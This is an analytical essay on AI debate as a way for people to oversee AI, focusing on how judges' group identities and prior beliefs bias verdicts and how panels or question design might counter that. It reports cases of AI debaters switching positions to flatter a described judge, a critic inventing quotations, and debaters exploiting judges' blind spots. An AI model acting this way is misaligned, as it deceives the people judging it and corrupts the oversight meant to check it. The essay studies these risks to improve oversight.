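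Asking judges whether they noticed identity appeals would not reliably measure them. In a fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues had AI and professional canvassers ask people to donate to Save the Children. Listeners rated the AI higher than the canvassers on "identity labeling", a tactic that casts the listener as a certain kind of person, even though the AI was instructed to explain what donations achieve. They also rated it higher on every other tactic the researchers asked about, which may only mean that they found it convincing. Examining the transcripts would be a better way to find out whether training increases identity appeals.

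### Does competition bring out more information?

*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017), an economics paper that does not discuss AI, models several senders who compete to persuade a receiver by choosing what she learns before she acts. Each sender can run a test, such as a survey of bus journeys. The receiver sees both the test and its result, then updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule.

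They found that competition doesn't always reveal more. Competing senders are certain to reveal at least as much as they would by coordinating if, and only if, each can add to what the others reveal until the receiver is as well informed as that sender wants her to be. This is because nobody can take information back. If debater B commissions a survey that leaves out night-shift workers, and their answers would help A, A can commission another that includes them.

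AI debate has the opposed interests that make this pressure strong, but it doesn't meet the condition. Word limits can stop a debater from adding everything that would help its side, and Kenton and colleagues needed such limits to keep their critic from exploiting the judge's preference for length. A rule that protects the judge from one kind of manipulation can therefore weaken the competition that would have informed her. Debaters can also make up results, as the critic did when it invented quotations, but senders in the model can't. The senders can offer only information, like the persuaders in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, so the model's result does not cover identity appeals.

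In *The Market for News*, Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) assume that readers enjoy news that confirms what they already believe, and that newspapers can slant their stories to please them. If all the readers share a belief, competing newspapers slant towards it just as a single newspaper would, though they charge less. If readers' beliefs differ, the newspapers divide the market, and each slants towards the extreme that suits its own readers. A reader who read all the papers could still piece together an unbiased picture.

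A debate judge is in that last reader's position because she has to read both sides. This is an advantage over the news market, where readers can choose only one side, but partisan motivated reasoning can stop her from weighing the two accounts evenly.

Debate more closely fits the case of readers who share a belief. If every judge in training were a suburban conservative, both debaters would gain from flattering suburban conservatives, and adding a third debater would not change that. A would still have to defend the charge, but would learn to defend it as the conservative choice.

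Competition could work better with a mixed group of judges than it does in the news market. A newspaper can lose its progressive readers and still profit from its conservative ones, but a debater that doesn't know who is judging can't choose its audience. If mentioning the council vote raises B's chance of winning by ten points with conservatives and lowers it by ten with progressives, B has no reason to mention it when the pool has equal numbers of each. Developers could therefore train debaters before varied judges and hide the judges' identities, so that appeals to one group lose as many verdicts as they win.

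A varied panel would still reward appeals that please almost everyone. El and Zou suggest that populist language spread so reliably in their experiment because it appeals to people of many backgrounds. "Ordinary people are tired of being ignored by the council" could win over the bus passenger as easily as the driver.

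## Questions where one answer already suits the judge's identity

Training debaters before varied judges can keep many identity appeals from helping debaters win, but it doesn't change what a particular judge believes before the debate. The suburban conservative begins only 35% confident that the congestion charge left poorer residents better off, so debater A starts behind even if debater B never mentions a group.

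### Four advantages for one answer

B could win before this judge for four different reasons, and a count of B's wins won't tell a researcher which one is responsible.

The simplest factor is the judge's prior lean. If she thinks road charges punish ordinary people, she will probably be quicker to accept specific claims that fit, such as that the buses run no faster. Carro and colleagues relied on this connection in their 2026 experiment, where people who held a false general belief about a technology were more likely to accept specific false claims about it.

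She may also respond more strongly to one side's appeals. Suppose she starts undecided. B says that every conservative on the council voted against the charge, and A says that conservative mayors elsewhere introduced similar ones. Both statements are true. If B's remark moves her ten points and A's moves her three, B gains even though both debaters appealed to her identity.

B may also have better material. Years of local campaigning could have produced a familiar story, with villains and a slogan, about officials who squeeze motorists to pay for pet projects. A has no such story about conservatives and road charges, and would have to invent one in a single turn. A good story for A's side might move the judge just as much, if one existed. Experimenters could test this by giving A a story that a separate group of conservatives rates as compelling as B's, and seeing whether B's advantage disappears.

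Finally, the debating models may argue B's answer better, perhaps because their training text contains stronger arguments against road charges than for them. This is easy to miss when both debaters are copies of one model, since whichever copy defends B's answer has the advantage.

In the small model, *c* is the prior lean. The other three advantages change how much one side gains from a turn of evidence or appeals.

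### How well a voter's politics predicts the verdict

In online debates between people, verdicts can strongly follow the audience's beliefs. Durmus and Cardie (2018), in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, collected 67,315 debates from debate.org, a website where two users argued over a claim and other users voted. Many users listed their political and religious views on their profiles, and their positions on issues such as abortion and welfare. Durmus and Cardie tried to predict each voter's choice from these profiles, the language of the debate, or both.

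In the political test, one debater was conservative and the other liberal, and every voter identified as one or the other. Voters awarded points for conduct, spelling, sources and, most importantly, convincing arguments. The table shows how often each method picked the debater who got more points from the voter.

| Information used | Debates about politics | Debates on all topics |
|---|---|---|
| None (always guess the more common winning side) | 50.9% | 51.8% |
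| Language of the debate | 59.6% | 56.9% |
| Match between voter and debater | 80.4% | 74.0% |
| Both | 81.8% | 75.2% |

In political debates, adding data on language to data on the voter's politics improved the prediction by only 1.4 points. In religious debates, Durmus and Cardie looked only at voters who had changed their position after the debate, and tried to predict which side had convinced them. Language did as well as matching religious views, with each predicting 65.4% of these cases. Beliefs may matter less among people open to changing their minds, but the topic differed too, so we can't tell from these two tests.

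The 80% figure probably overstates how much a lean would matter in an AI debate. Voters could see the debaters' profiles, so a conservative voter may have rewarded a fellow conservative as well as an answer they agreed with. The language measures were also crude: they covered things like length, politeness, questions and exclamation marks, but not whether an argument was sound. Because they gave the same prediction for everyone who voted on a debate, even a perfect version could not have exceeded 75.4% in politics.

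*An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion* (2022), a later analysis that included online debates, also found that prior beliefs strongly influenced the outcome. The features that predicted whether a particular audience would respond to an argument usually did not predict its overall popularity well. A debater that knows the judge's group could therefore choose different arguments than a debater that knows only what most people like.

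### What the disadvantaged debater can do

Exposure can't remove a prior lean, because a judge can lean toward one side without hearing any identity appeal. Suppose B reports fares and bus times and the conservative judge accepts them a little too readily. B has made no identity appeal, and A would be making a false accusation if it said otherwise. Deterrence doesn't help either, because in the small model a lean can fully make up for one side's weaker evidence even when neither side makes an appeal.

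Exposure can correct more when the judge responds too strongly to B's appeals, or when B has the better stories. But she may have absorbed the story about greedy officials years ago, in which case it is already part of her lean and B can benefit from it without telling it.

A has three obvious alternatives, and no experiment has compared them directly.

A could present more evidence. If the judge's lean is −0.6, A's evidence has to be worth 0.6 more than B's just to bring her to 50%. Attacking B's evidence is not enough, because a judge who discards B's survey returns to her lean, which already favours B. A has to establish its own answer, and this may be harder to learn than criticising B's. In their maths debates, Kenton and colleagues found that convincing a judge to adopt the true solution appeared considerably harder to learn than pointing out mistakes. The word limits in those debates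 could also stop the critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

Even so, evidence can overcome a wrong starting belief. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment, human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy produced no gain. The debaters did not know the judges' beliefs, so they could not tailor their arguments to them. In Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 debates, debaters mostly relied on conflicting evidence, whatever the judge believed. But debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for people with mainstream beliefs (15.17%) than for sceptics (4.73%).

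Another option is to appeal to a different identity that the judge holds. If she looks after an elderly father who no longer drives, A could say, "As a carer, you know how hard a late bus makes things for a family." AI systems can already tailor arguments in a similar way, and *The Moral Debater* (2022) studied arguments that a computer had framed around chosen moral values. If the question is whether to keep the charge, A's remark could remind her of something she cares about and had overlooked, but if the question is whether poorer residents gained, it is just another identity appeal. If it worked, it would offset her lean without giving her any information about the buses, and B could reply by addressing her as a taxpayer.

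A could also point out the judge's lean: "Suburban drivers tend to assume that this charge failed, so please look at the fares before you decide." This is mild and may be true, but it gives her no reason to think her assumption is wrong. She might also hear it as a claim that people like her can't think straight, which would help B. The organisers are better placed to raise the lean, because they can give every judge the same warning before the debate and aren't defending an answer. I expect evidence to be A's best choice on the factual question, because it is the only one of the three options that leaves the council better informed.

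### When debaters choose the congenial answer

When debaters choose their own answers, as in the original proposal, the judge's identity can affect which answers anyone defends.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied this choice in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, using questions with no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. They asked four language models (GPT-o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) for a position on each of 300 questions several times, in different wordings. They kept the 145 questions on which all four models gave consistent answers and treated those answers as the models' prior beliefs.

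Before each debate, a model read a description of the judge and chose which position to defend. The researchers had written the description to conflict with the model's own answer. For example, a model that put duty above revenge read about a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice. All four models often abandoned their earlier position for the one that suited the judge, but they rarely switched when they had no description. Claude and Gemini switched more often in consultancy, where nobody would argue back, while the two GPT models switched more often in debate.

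If both debaters can choose their positions, both could pick the answer that suits the judge's identity, and the judge would hear no disagreement. Carro and colleagues avoided this by automatically giving the opponent the other position. In the congestion-charge debate, two models that know the judge is a suburban conservative might both argue that the charge failed. Withholding the judge's identity would remove their most direct reason to do so.

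The experiment can't show whether choosing the answer that suits the judge's identity wins more debates, because the debaters were flattering a vindictive judge whose description only they had read. The actual judge was another AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the researchers told to be objective.

All four models were more persuasive when they defended the position they had originally favoured. Carro and colleagues measured this with Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. In debates where the two sides took turns, GPT-o3 rated 107.6 overall and Claude Sonnet 4 only 6.0, but the two were almost level when each defended the position it favoured. Speaking second also helped in these debates. An unbiased judge should have chosen the second speaker in about half of the 290 debates between each pair of models, but in five of the six pairings the second speaker won far more often.

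Carro and colleagues take the first result as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. It could also come from the judge already favoring one answer. Language models learn from similar text and may share many moral opinions. If so, a debater arguing for its own view was often arguing for the judge's view too. This explanation also fits their finding that debaters won less often with arguments against their own view, even though GPT-5-chat rated those arguments as clearer, more relevant and better supported when it compared arguments individually.

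The judge also tended to choose the same position on a question no matter who defended it. On average, its most common choice on a question accounted for 86% of its verdicts in debates with turns and 78% in consultancy. Coin tosses would give about 61% and 64% for the same numbers of verdicts. Carro and colleagues suggest that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. But some of the dilemmas were easy, such as whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications he doesn't have, and a good judge should answer those the same way every time.

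### Measuring or balancing the lean

Organisers can ask for the judge's answer before the debate and compare it with her verdict afterwards. Suppose the conservative goes from 35% to 50% confidence in A's answer, and the progressive goes from 65% to 78%. The debate moved both of them towards A by about 0.6 on the scale of L, although only the progressive now clearly supports A.

Rewarding debaters for this movement would stop B from benefiting from the lean, but it would also ignore what the judge already knew. Kovařík and Carey describe an unbiased judge as one who starts from the true probabilities. If most earlier charges had left poorer residents worse off, 35% might be a sensible starting point. The comparison is therefore more useful for detecting a lean than for correcting one.

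Swapping the debaters' sides is fairer to them but doesn't make the verdict more accurate. With equal evidence, each debater would win 65% of the time when defending B's answer before the conservative judge and 35% when defending A's. Their chances are equal over both debates, but the council still hears 65% of the time that the charge failed. A swap can show that models argue one side better only if the debaters are different models with different tendencies.

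A panel of judges with opposed identities can correct the verdict. Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges, but a random panel tends to share the population's lean. In a city where 70% of residents are conservative, a random panel of three has a conservative majority 78% of the time, so organisers would have to balance the panel deliberately.

The gain depends on how the judges' errors are related. Carro and colleagues' 2026 paper describes a theoretical analysis by Voudouris and colleagues (2026), which suggests that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries may reduce the risk. Voudouris said in a talk that debaters can steer an argument towards the judge's blind spots. B could do this without any identity appeal by spending its turns on council waste, a subject on which the conservative needs little convincing,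 instead of on bus times. On a mixed panel, the progressive might see through this. But if both judges overestimate how many poor residents drive, B can exploit that error with both.

Suppose a council in the small model has a progressive and a conservative judge whose leans are opposite and equally strong, and it accepts a verdict only if they agree. Suppose also that the evidence favours B by 1, so an undecided judge would pick B's answer 73% of the time.

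| Strength of each judge's lean | Progressive picks B | Conservative picks B | They agree | B wins when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60% | 83% | 57% | 88% |
| 3 | 12% | 98% | 13% | 88% |

When the judges agree, their leans cancel out and the verdict favours the better-supported answer 88% of the time in both rows. But judges with strong leans agree in only 13% of debates, so the council usually gets no verdict. A mixed panel therefore balances the judges' leans when the evidence can overcome them, and mostly splits when it can't. The calculation assumes that the judges vote independently and have equally strong leans, which would be only roughly true of real panels.

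A panel that must always reach a majority could give its judges unequal votes. In the 2026 experiment, a weighted vote was the most accurate way to combine human judges' verdicts, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Confident verdicts after a debate were also more reliable. But on a partisan question, giving confident judges more weight could favour strong partisans, because party cues can also raise confidence.

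Panels of AI judges are harder to balance, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-judge panel was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 points better than the best single judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that going from one vote to five raised a small model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Mixing models from different families did not make their errors independent when they all received the same prompt. Disagreement on a panel isn't necessarily a good sign either. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), an AI jury was unanimous in only 38.3% of its decisions on 60 debates, and the researchers did not rely on its verdicts because they had no correct answers to check them against. None of these studies involved group loyalties. Instructing models to play a progressive and a conservative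 might produce more varied errors, or just caricatures.

Organisers could also change what they ask the judge. *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes protocols that break a problem into a tree of smaller questions and consult a person only at the ends of the branches. "Did the average journey on the number 9 bus take less time this spring than two years ago?" appeals less to either side's identity than "Did the charge help poorer residents?" Identity could still bias the result when somebody decides which small questions matter and how to combine the answers.

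### When a congenial verdict is not an error

All these remedies treat the judge's lean as a source of error. That is reasonable for a question with a correct answer, but whether to keep the charge is a different kind of question. The suburban conservative may value low household costs and the freedom to drive more than faster journeys for bus passengers. If she understands the facts and votes to scrap the charge for that reason, her verdict suits her identity without being a mistake. She may have learned those values from her upbringing and neighbours, but the progressive may have learned different values the same way.

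For the same reason, Durmus and Cardie's 80% is not an error rate. Voters on a political claim may have chosen the debater who shared their politics because that debater appealed to principles they held. Carro and colleagues (2025) could not calculate accuracy either, because their dilemmas had no correct answers.

On a value question, a verdict that suits the judge's identity can still go wrong, because she may be following her group instead of the values she shares with it. Organisers could test this by telling half of the conservative judges that conservative mayors had introduced similar charges. If that information alone reversed many verdicts, those judges probably weren't applying a settled view about costs and driving. Some might defend the change, because a trusted party can be a sensible guide to a policy they haven't studied, but the council would at least know that these verdicts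 depended on the party's position.

Her opinion of the charge may also bias her view of the facts. If she opposes it, she has a reason to believe it didn't help the poor, because that spares her a difficult choice between other people's journeys and her own costs. The council could reduce this problem by having a mixed panel settle the factual question first, then giving the panel's findings to everyone who judges the value question.

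The factual question also involves a value judgement. Suppose 9,000 poorer bus passengers save six minutes a trip while 600 night-shift cleaners pay the charge. Whether poorer residents are "better off" depends on how one weighs a small gain for many against a larger loss for a few. Two judges could agree on every number and still give different answers, so the council should decide how to measure the result before the debaters start.

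If progressives and conservatives disagree about whether journeys became shorter, at least one group is wrong and the council needs better evidence. If they agree about the journeys and the fares but disagree about keeping the charge, the council learns how residents' priorities differ. Reporting each group's votes would be more informative than forcing a majority, which would mostly reflect who was on the panel.

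Using such verdicts to train an AI system is also risky. Carro and colleagues warned in 2025 that poor training signals on subjective questions risk amplifying flattery and bias. If a model's reward depends on pleasing each judge, it may learn to tell conservatives to scrap the charge and progressives to keep it. A resident can reasonably decide by her own values, but a model that gives her the answer she already favours doesn't help her weigh them. Developers could instead reward the model for setting out the facts both groups accept and stating which value each recommendation depends on.
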